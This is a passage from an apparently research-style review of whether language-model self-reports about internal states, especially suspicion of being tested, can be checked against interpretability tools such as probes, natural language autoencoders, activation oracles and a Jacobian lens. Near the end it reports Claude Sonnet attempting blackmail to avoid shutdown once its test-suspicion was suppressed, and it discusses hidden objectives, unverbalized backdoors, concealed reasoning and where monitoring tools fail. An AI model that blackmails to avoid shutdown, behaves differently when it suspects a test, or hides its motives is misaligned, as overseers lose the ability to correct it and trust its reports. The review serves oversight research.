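Singh and colleagues raised the same objection to a more elaborate experiment, which Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) reported in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. The experiment involved conflicts between a model's knowledge and the claims in its prompt. For example, the model might be told that the capital of France is New York and then asked for the capital.

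The researchers took the activations from the model's reasoning and inserted each one into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". Then they checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. The Belief Dominance of Paris is the share of activations that lead to a mention of Paris, so if 300 out of 1,000 do, it is 0.3. They sorted these values into low, medium and high, gave the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to classify new prompts.

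Singh and colleagues trained probes on the layer-0 vectors of two names, the subject of the question and the false answer (France and New York in this example). The probes got no other part of the prompt and no indication that it contained a false claim.

| Belief Dominance being predicted | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the probe on two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
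| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues say the likely explanation is something as simple as how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably. The comparison is slightly uneven because the probes trained on 450 prompts and the models had only 30 examples. The comparison therefore shows that the names contain enough information to match the models, but not that anyone could extract it from 30 examples.

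Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had anticipated the worry about surface patterns, so they kept the question's text the same and injected an activation representing the false answer. Gemma then predicted a high Belief Dominance for that answer in 47 percent of cases, up from 17 percent. This shows that Gemma's predictions depend on its activations, but that is true of everything a model writes. Singh and colleagues argue that Gemma may be estimating the value from the names, and that the injection disturbs the estimate much as changing the names would. They compare this with judging whether a review is positive, which nobody calls introspection, although it also depends on a model's activations.

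Neither research team appears to have published a reply. Singh and colleagues thank Steinmetz Yalon and Geva, two of the researchers behind Belief Dominance, for sharing their data and helping refine the argument.

The objection also applies to a companion experiment in which Li and colleagues asked models to change their own activations, since a model can do that by writing a more moral sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) made this point in *In-Context Neurofeedback* and prevented it by having models repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score that was not explained to them. The researchers found a statistically significant effect in 45 of 120 comparisons, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets.

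### Changing the state and checking the report

A stricter test changes an internal value and checks whether the report changes too. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to report signals such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers changed the neuron's activation, the reports often failed to reflect the new value. For neurons in late layers, except at the final positions, the reports were no better than chance. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information that usually goes with it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

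It would also be suspicious if a model reported inserted values correctly but natural ones badly, because it may only be detecting that something is unusual. Tang and colleagues therefore require a model to pass both tests. They found that training on inserted values as well as natural ones removed most of the bypass. It also made reports about natural values more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, where the correlations a model learned may no longer hold.

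The ability didn't extend to neurons or layers absent from the training. Applying the same method to a model's suspicion that it is being tested would be even harder, because researchers can set one neuron to an exact value but don't know how to do that for a suspicion.

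## Can a tool that describes activations in words be trusted as a reference?

A researcher has to choose a state before training a probe to find it, whereas a verbalizer describes an activation in ordinary English, so its description can include a state that nobody thought to look for. One description that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues quote includes the words "this is a safety evaluation context", which a researcher could compare directly with a model's denial that it suspected a test. But the description, like a self-report, is a language model's text about an internal state, so it can also be fluent and wrong.

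### From activation to text and back

The natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target, the model whose activations researchers want to read. The researchers record an activation *h* at one layer of the target, about two thirds of the way through in most of their experiments.

The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One position in the prompt holds *h* itself, where the starting vector of a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the chosen one, reads those passages and computes *ĥ*, its estimate of the original activation. Training adjusts both models to make this loss as small as possible:

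loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns through ordinary training on pairs of texts and activations. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

Plain copies of the target can't do this at first. They have never received an activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next word. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what they contained. After the warm start, the descriptions typically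 explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The main stage of training therefore includes a penalty for changing the verbalizer too much. In simplified form, its reward is:

reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² − *β* × (change since the warm start)

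The last term, called a KL penalty, measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word have moved since the warm start, and *β* sets its strength. By the end of training, the autoencoders for three Claude models explained between 60% and 80% of the variance. The reconstructions miss the rest, so a description that doesn't mention suspicion is only weak evidence that suspicion was absent.

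### Asking about an activation

An activation oracle answers a question instead of writing an open-ended description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of the target to do this. The oracle's prompt contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and they add the target's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders. They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. Training uses no reconstructor because the right answer to every question is known from the text.

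An oracle might therefore only recover the text and answer from that. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles had to answer questions about that person, such as what their favourite food was. Their answers were right about 14 percent of the time for the open models, compared with about 5 percent for untrained copies. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35 percent of the time. So the oracles recovered some information that wasn't in the prompt, but most of their answers were wrong. The fine-tuned models were themselves close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so their activations may not have held the facts very reliably.

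The oracles were also never trained to express uncertainty, and they often guess when they have little information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. In one test, the question could be worded as "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or as whether the assistant had answered that way out of ethical concern. Another oracle explained a reply about electronic locks with a made-up story about a memorable brand name. The researchers had trained the oracles on a small, narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

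If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model suspected a test, a yes may come more from the question than from the activation, because the question suggests a plausible answer. A verbalizer's mention of a test is stronger evidence when no question prompted it. A researcher who uses an oracle could ask the same question, in several wordings, about activations from ordinary conversations and check how often it answers yes.

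### How many of the claims are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on claims that anyone can check by reading the passage it describes. They ran it on passages of ordinary writing. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted the checkable claims from each description and judged whether the passage supported them. Haiku also sorted the claims by how specific they were. For a passage about Korean history, a claim might concern the theme (the Joseon dynasty), an entity (a particular king) or a detail (an alleged quotation).

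*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the passages supported 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent about entities and 24 percent about details. Many of the false claims were near misses. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

The researchers ran the verbalizer on each of the last ten tokens of a passage and found that a claim in the final description was more likely to be true if it had also appeared in earlier ones. This supports their habit of reading descriptions for recurring themes. But repetition is only limited confirmation, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all. For example, if the verbalizer wrongly associates Korean records with one chronicle,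 it may name that chronicle in all ten descriptions.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it most, followed by deleting a false but related claim, then an unrelated one. In individual descriptions, the differences were too noisy to show whether a given claim was true.

All of these results are about the input text. Rereading it can't confirm or refute a claim that the model suspects manipulation, and the study doesn't give an error rate for claims of that kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, recommends treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for the others. This is a sensible precaution, but the true rate could be higher or lower than that. The verbalizer first learned to write about a model's thinking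 from Claude's guesses, which is a reason to expect more errors, but an activation may represent a strong suspicion more clearly than a detail such as the name of a minor king.

A claim that the text doesn't support may still be right about the activation. If a model misreads a passage or anticipates what comes next, an accurate description of the activation will include things the passage never mentions. The 24 percent figure for details therefore measures accuracy about the text, which isn't quite the same as accuracy about the activation.

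### Better reconstruction, worse claims

For the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models, and the descriptions became less accurate as reconstruction improved. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model judged 76 to 93 percent of the claims in their descriptions to be contradicted or unsupported by the source text.

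The same descriptions were still informative enough for another judge, which saw only the description, to pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. One of the source texts identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about to end a sentence with someone's real name, but it contained the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell instead.

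Zhang and Turner tested how much reconstruction depends on the claims being true. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with a normal warm start and another with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The two reconstructed almost the same share of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68. Only 7.6 percent of the first autoencoder's claims were plausible descriptions of the text, compared with 0.7 percent of the second's. The first had started at 21 percent and got worse during training.

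They suggest two explanations. The first is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up everything else, and the passage about the last word seems to contribute most to the reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start included only those passages reached 0.67. The second is that false claims may follow a pattern. If a verbalizer always writes about Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about Latin American textiles, a reconstructor can learn that the villages indicate textiles.

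Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and Zhang and Turner used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's setup. The text from their normal autoencoder also contained far fewer plausible claims than the text from Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, possibly because of the difference in scale. But the Opus autoencoder had the lower reconstruction score, 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to how much to trust the text.

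Training with a different loss seems to reduce unsupported and contradicted claims. Lek and colleagues reward a description for narrowing the range of activations that would fit it, rather than for allowing one good guess. Suppose a description rules out every direction except two opposite ones. The best single guess is their average, which is zero, so only the new loss gives credit for this very informative description. For Gemma-3-12B, 61 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted with the new loss, compared with 78 percent with the standard one. Classification accuracy was about the same.

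### Enough to identify an activation

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental than errors of detail. Reconstruction rewards text that picks out the right activation, and text can do that without describing what the activation does. Their example is a description with two clauses, first that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Deleting the second clause, or replacing it with a false one (for instance, that the model is estimating the reader's social class), might then not change the reconstruction. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, the loss rewards it for moving *ĥ* closer to *h*, whether or not it is true.

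If a model's activation represents an intention to soften bad news, naming a different intention should move *ĥ* in the wrong direction and lower the verbalizer's reward, but only if the reconstructor takes the words in their usual sense. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "suspicious" whenever the target was trusting and "trusting" whenever it was suspicious. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn the reversed code, and the loss would be just as low. Only the warm start and the KL penalty hold the words to their normal meanings. The warm start gave the verbalizer reasonably good examples of those meanings for claims about a text, but its examples for claims about a model's intentions were Claude's guesses.

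Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes in the wording by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The activations could still be reconstructed almost as well, which is good evidence against such codes. But the test wouldn't reveal a reversed meaning, because a reconstructor that treats "suspicious" as meaning trusting would probably treat "wary" the same way.

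*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to measure the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. In each comparison, the winning description was the one that brought the reconstructor closer to the real activation. The verbalizer's description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. Against near-copies with one claim changed, such as *trademark* replaced with *copyright*, it won only 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 47 to 73 percent, which includes chance. The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth. Changes like this increased its error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

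The test depends on the verbalizer's original description being true. That is doubtful, since Lek and colleagues found that 93 percent of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. When the original claim was false, the test compared two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer the original. The 60 percent figure may therefore understate how well the reconstructor performs. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, so Šekrst and Geld's argument about what an activation does remains untested.

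In this literature, *faithful* can mean that a description is true of an activation or that it describes what the model goes on to compute. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses the word in the first sense, for individual claims, and explicitly leaves out the second. A model's statement that it refused because a request seemed dangerous is a claim about what it computed, so a description could be faithful in Dingeto's sense and still not show whether that statement is right.

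### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

A description can be tested by changing it and seeing whether the target changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally finishes the couplet with something like "a starving rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme before starting the second line.

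The researchers edited the description, turning "rabbit" into "mouse", "habit" into "house" and "carrots" into "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

Then they added this direction to the target's real activation at the line break:

*h*(new) = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

*α* sets the size of the push relative to the activation's length. Once *α* reached about 0.5, Opus stopped ending on "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and the edit worked roughly half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

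This is much better evidence than the reconstruction score, because the result depends on the target's behaviour and could have been negative. If Opus denied having planned the rhyme, the experiment would count against the denial. The evidence is still limited. The edited description contained both "mouse" and "house", so the push may simply have made those words more likely. The researchers acknowledge this possibility for "mouse". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work with attribution graphs had located the planning.

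A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, and added the resulting direction to the activation at that point. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random direction instead. Since the edit only swapped "reward" for "penalty", it can't have worked by promoting a particular answer. The researchers conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

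Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the answer but not that it must be a belief. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so Opus may react much as it would to an instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. The edit could have the same effect whether the activation is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers.

These experiments may test the autoencoder's reconstructor more than its verbalizer. The reconstructor produces the push by turning the words "mouse" and "rabbit" into directions, and it might produce a similar push from any text that contains those words, including a description of an activation where the model had planned no rhyme. A random direction doesn't control for that. A better control would make the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation. If the push worked equally well, the experiment would show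 that the reconstructor can turn the words into suitable directions, but it would give little evidence about whether the verbalizer was right to use them.

Even so, editing is a practical way to check single claims, and Šekrst and Geld recommend it themselves. A researcher edits the clause in question and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the clause. If it does, the researcher can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the model's behaviour with what the clause predicts.

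The successes so far come from a few chosen cases. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, including several of the autoencoder's inventors, tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two inputs were named *max* and *min*. When the researchers renamed them *a* and *b*, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from the original transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Giving it access to an autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions.

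The verbalizer's descriptions almost always mentioned both the concept in question and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour. We would expect this if the descriptions identify activations without explaining them. The descriptions could still be accurate, but an accurate description can add nothing to what a capable reader gets from the transcript. A description that leaves out the cause is of little use for checking a model's account of why it did something.

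### A copy of the model it describes

A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target has an advantage because it already uses the same internal representations. Work cited in *Activation Oracles* found that models explain their own computations better than a different model does.

The copy also has everything else the target learned, so it can combine partial information from the activation with that knowledge, as it may have done with the Korean chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that there is no way to tell which part of an activation led to which words. This matters even in their auditing experiment, where descriptions helped to expose a hidden objective. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with that objective, so some of what it wrote could have come from its own weights rather than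 the activation.

Šekrst and Geld point out that the verbalizer also inherits the target's vocabulary for describing itself. They argue that a model learns this vocabulary in training rather than by reading its own internal states. If a model has learned to say it feels uncertain whenever a question is hard, a verbalizer copied from it may write "uncertain" for any activation that reflects a hard question. The warm start adds the habits of another model, the Claude model that wrote the summaries.

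Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer, a copy of the target model, might in one respect be more trustworthy than the target itself. A model that is concealing something has an incentive to lie in a self-report, while training rewards the verbalizer for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. The verbalizer also works from one activation, not the whole conversation, so it has less chance to infer an answer the target never reached. These differences are reasons to expect fewer lies and less after-the-fact reasoning, but they help less against sincere mistakes, such as those Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers presumably made about the stockings.

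The model and the verbalizer may both be unable to describe some states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, which the model may be unable to put into words even though other tools can detect it. A verbalizer made from that model might have the same difficulty. If neither reported a trigger, the verbalizer's output would then add little evidence that there wasn't one. A probe or a sparse autoencoder could still detect the trigger, because it doesn't need the model to put anything into words.

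## When a report and a tool agree, could both be wrong for the same reason?

Tools other than a verbalizer copied from a model may also share the model's errors. The value of an agreement between the report and the tool depends on how often both are wrong in the same cases.

The text a model reads can make both the report and the tool wrong. The multiple-choice homework that misled the example probe could also lead to a wrong report. If asked whether it suspected a test, the model might say yes because the homework looks like one. The probe and the report would then agree even if the model suspected nothing while doing the homework. Singh and colleagues addressed this problem with a layer-0 control, which measured how well the words alone predicted the answer.

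Training labels can also make a report and a tool wrong for the same reason. If researchers labelled a probe's training examples by asking models whether they suspected a test, the probe would learn to predict what models say, and would agree with them even if they were usually mistaken. Natural language autoencoders may have a milder version of this problem, since their verbalizers first learned from summaries that Claude wrote. When a Claude model's account of itself matches a verbalizer's description, both may reflect Claude's ideas about how language models think.

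A report and a tool that draw on the same representation will both be right if it accurately represents the model's own suspicion that it is being tested. But if the representation only concerns tests as a topic, both will be wrong whenever somebody mentions an exam.

### What shared errors do to the numbers

The worked example with 2,000 cases assumed independent errors. Now suppose that the errors tend to coincide, while the tool keeps its sensitivity of 80 percent and specificity of 90 percent, and the report its 60 and 95 percent. Covariance measures by how much the chance of two events happening together exceeds what independence would give. With a covariance of 0.10 when the state is present and 0.04 when it is absent:

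P(both yes, if present) = 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.58

P(both yes, if absent) = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.045

The other rows follow by subtraction.

| | State present | State absent | Total | Chance that the state is present | The same chance with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both yes** | 348 | 63 | 411 | 85% | 98% |
| **Only the tool yes** | 132 | 77 | 209 | 63% | 59% |
| **Only the report yes** | 12 | 7 | 19 | 63% | 53% |
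| **Both no** | 108 | 1,253 | 1,361 | 8% | 4% |

The report and the tool now agree in 1,772 cases instead of 1,540, although neither has become more accurate. Wrong agreements have risen from 55 to 171. A researcher who scored the report against the tool would calculate a sensitivity of 411/620, or 66 percent, and a specificity of 1,361/1,380, or 99 percent, both higher than the true values. With independent errors, the same procedure made the report look less accurate than it was.

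These covariances are close to the maximums for measures this accurate, which are 0.12 and 0.045. If the covariances were half as large, the apparent figures would be 57 and 94 percent, close to the true ones, because the effects of the tool's independent errors and the shared errors would nearly cancel. Even then, when the report and the tool both said yes, they would be right only 90 percent of the time.

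The totals can't show whether the report and the tool share errors. A perfect tool and a report with a sensitivity of 66 percent and a specificity of 99 percent would produce exactly the same four numbers. Three independent totals were already too few to determine five unknowns, and allowing for correlation adds two more.

### A lens built from what a model tends to say

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is connected with self-reports by definition. For any activation, it ranks the words that the activation, on average, disposes the model to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

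To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation *h* at position *t* would change the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. For tiny changes the effect is proportional, and a table called a Jacobian holds the proportions. They average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

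To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged table and apply the model's own last steps:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here *norm* rescales the vector, *W* is the table the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because, in any one prompt, an activation might lead to a word by accident. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own direction, called its J-lens vector, which researchers can add to an activation or remove from it.

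Gurnee and colleagues were looking for representations that a model can put into words, so they expected some relationship "by construction" between the lens and the model's reports. Their first experiment confirmed this. They told Sonnet to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", the word *Soccer* ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the J-lens vectors for *Soccer* and *Rugby*, it answered "Rugby".

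In the second experiment, the researchers told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the vector for *lightning* while the model read the question, it mentioned lightning only when it named the thought. Across 100 concepts, the model named the right one in most trials.

An observation that led to the second experiment shows how a report and a tool can agree on something false. Before injecting anything, the researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The word the model was most likely to add was *elephant*. The lens also ranked *elephant* high while the model was reading the question. The report matched the lens, and the word was there before the model answered, but nobody had implanted it. The model may simply associate questions about unwanted thoughts with elephants.

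### What follows from the definition

The researchers then tested whether J-lens vectors have a special role in reports or any representation of a concept would do. They recorded Sonnet's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split the result into what they call the J-space component, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They repeated the naming experiment with each part, scaled to the same size, and counted a swap as successful if the new word was among the model's five most likely answers.

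| What they swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The split sorts directions by their average effect on words, so the part with the larger effect should change the spoken word more often. That result doesn't by itself show that a small part of the model's activity holds whatever the model can report. The experiment could still have failed, because an average over 1,000 prompts needn't predict what a large change does in a particular one. Its success is good evidence that the lens measures a disposition to speak, but it isn't independent evidence that what the model says about itself is true.

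The researchers also repeated the swap of the remainder while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, and the swap's effect fell to zero. They conclude that even the remainder works through the J-space. But they describe holding the coordinates at every layer. Near the end of the network, J-lens vectors are almost the same as the directions that set the next word's score, so holding the coordinates there comes close to fixing the answer.

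There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, and together they may span all of it, so the J-space isn't a separate compartment. It is small only because the researchers limit how many vectors can combine at once, usually to 25. The lens also covers only concepts with a one-token name, so it can't show whether a model has thoughts that don't fit into words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their account may be incomplete for this reason.

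### What goes further

Other experiments test whether words in the lens affect anything besides the word the model says. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet answers 8. The word *spider* appears in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. Replacing it with *ant* changed Sonnet's answer to 6. Swaps like this changed the answer as predicted in 70 percent of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

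The definition doesn't guarantee this result, since a word the model might say later need not be a step in its reasoning. The *spider* vector might have contained a trace of *8*, but swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. The researchers also built probes for the intermediate concepts without using the lens. Swapping a probe's J-space component gave the predicted answer in 61 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. The remainder did much better than in the naming experiment, even though only the model's most likely answer counted here. One would expect this if the lens captures what a model can say more completely than what it reasons with.

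The lens can also miss information that a model is using. Earlier research found that models track how many characters a line contains so they can break it in the right place. Sonnet did this without any number appearing in the lens, and changing the lens coordinates for numbers didn't affect its line breaks. When the researchers asked Sonnet how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions and it answered 46. If a model didn't mention the count and the lens showed no numbers, the model's report would seem complete. Asking about the count doesn't make the agreement easier to interpret, because the question itself makes the number appear in the lens.

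A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a more practical case. The researchers gave Sonnet a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. They then removed the J-lens vectors for words such as *fake*, *fictional* and *simulation*. Sonnet called the scenario a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, which is unsurprising because they had removed its disposition to use such words. But it also attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This change in behavior is much better evidence that the suspicion mattered than any match between Sonnet's words and the lens.

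Reports of experience are harder to support this way. While Sonnet narrated its stream of consciousness, *thinking* was among the lens's top ten words in 58 percent of the positions and layers checked, *feeling* in 17 percent and *conscious* in 7 percent. Removing the strongest J-lens vectors made its account mechanical and detached, but it had the same effect when Sonnet described how a person feels on opening an unexpected letter and when it wrote fiction. The model seems to need these vectors to write about anyone's experience, including its own.

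Training can change both what a model says and what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku partway through tasks and trained it to give a thoughtful answer when asked to reflect on its principles. Later, the lens showed more words such as *honestly* and *ethical* even when Haiku wasn't asked to reflect. Its average dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the ethical words raised the score to 0.22, so they influenced Haiku's behaviour on this test. Without these behavioural results, a match between Haiku's statements about its principles and the ethical words in its lens would have shown only that the training had changed both. Training a model to describe feelings might produce the same kind of match.

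Dehaene and Naccache (2026) made a similar distinction in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory that inspired the research, and their questions led Anthropic to run further experiments. They call the ability to report "the very thing the J-space was built to capture", and give more weight to the J-space's role in reasoning and its separation from routine processing. They want to know whether the lens also reflects the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

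Dehaene and Naccache also point out that people invent explanations of their own thinking, and they suspect that the J-space has the same weakness. They cite the finding that Claude's explanation of how it adds doesn't match how it actually adds. If researchers applied the lens while Claude was explaining that it had carried the one, they would probably find *carry*, because Claude was about to say it. A reading taken during the addition, before anyone asked for an explanation, would be better evidence of how Claude added.

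### Changing the prompt but not the state

Accurate reports don't reveal how a model produces them. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, gives a short argument for this. One model might read one of its internal states and report it. A second model could instead use a table that lists how often the first gives each answer to every possible prompt, and pick an answer at random with the same frequencies, without reading any state. The two would be equally accurate however many prompts a researcher tried. The researcher could tell them apart only by changing the state while keeping the prompt the same.

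In ordinary use, a new prompt changes the model's activations and also gives the model new clues about what to say. A tool's reading and the model's report can therefore rise and fall together even if the report never depends on the internal state it describes.

The paper tests the opposite change, which keeps the state in question fixed and varies the prompt. The researchers steered three open models towards joy, anger, fear and calm, and recorded their answers to 20 questions. Then they stopped steering and asked each model what it would say if somebody steered it towards, for example, joy. In some conditions the prompt first gave examples of answers from a different emotion, such as anger. They scored each prediction by the words it shared with the two sets of recorded answers:

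source pull = overlap with the wrong emotion's answer − overlap with the named emotion's answer

Overlap runs from 0 to 1, so a positive result means that the prediction was closer to the wrong emotion.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four wrong examples | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Wrong examples, structured answer | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
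| The same, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| The same, falsely labelled | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The last three rows use a different answer format, so they are comparable only with one another. In these conditions, the researchers tested whether the role assigned to the examples mattered. When the models first had to state correctly which emotion the examples came from, the pull nearly disappeared. When they had to attribute the examples to the wrong emotion, Gemma and Llama moved towards the examples again, but Qwen didn't. More examples had a stronger effect, and after eight the pull was about 0.11 for both Qwen and Gemma.

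These shifts are consistent but small. Answers from models that were actually steered scored between −0.75 and −0.96, so even Llama moved only about 14 percent of the way across the available range. In the first row, which had no misleading examples, the predictions were barely closer to the right answers than to the wrong ones, so there was little accuracy for misleading examples to reduce.

Nobody was steering the models when they answered, so they also had no relevant state to consult. They had only the name of an emotion and whatever they could predict about themselves. A person asked how they would behave when furious might also rely on examples, yet still know when they are furious. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reports of current states, but its method could be used to test them. A researcher could inject a concept, surround the question with misleading examples,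 and check whether the report matches the concept or the examples. Applying the same test to the tool would show whether the prompt misleads both.

### Do loops in the words match loops in the activations?

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) looked for agreement between a model's reports and its activations while letting the model invent its own vocabulary. Each prompt asked Llama 3.1 70B for 1,000 numbered observations of what happens inside it when it processes the question "what are you?". Dadfar counted loop words, such as *loop*, *recursive* and *circular*, and measured how closely the length of the activation vector at each token tracked its length at the token before. Across 50 runs, the word count and this measure had a correlation of 0.44. In 25 ordinary texts about subjects such as roller coasters and knitting, the correlation was 0.05, although loop words were about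 nine times as common.

Dadfar concluded that the words track the model's computation only when it is examining itself, but words such as *surge* did not fit this pattern. Their use correlated with higher peaks in activation length during self-examination (0.44), and more strongly in texts about things like ocean waves (0.60).

A simpler explanation for the loops is that long outputs from language models often become repetitive. A model that has started to repeat itself will write more, use words like *loop* more often, and probably have more similar activations from one token to the next. The word *pull*, which came from the instructions and describes nothing internal, had a correlation of 0.40 with the same measure. Dadfar chose not to correct for length, reasoning that deeper self-examination produces longer text. But that assumes the runs contain self-examination, which the correlation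 was meant to help establish.

The contrast with ordinary text is also uncertain. With only 50 and 25 runs, a standard test for the difference between correlations of 0.44 and 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.10. Five groups of words and six activation measures make 30 possible pairings, so one strong correlation could easily be due to chance.

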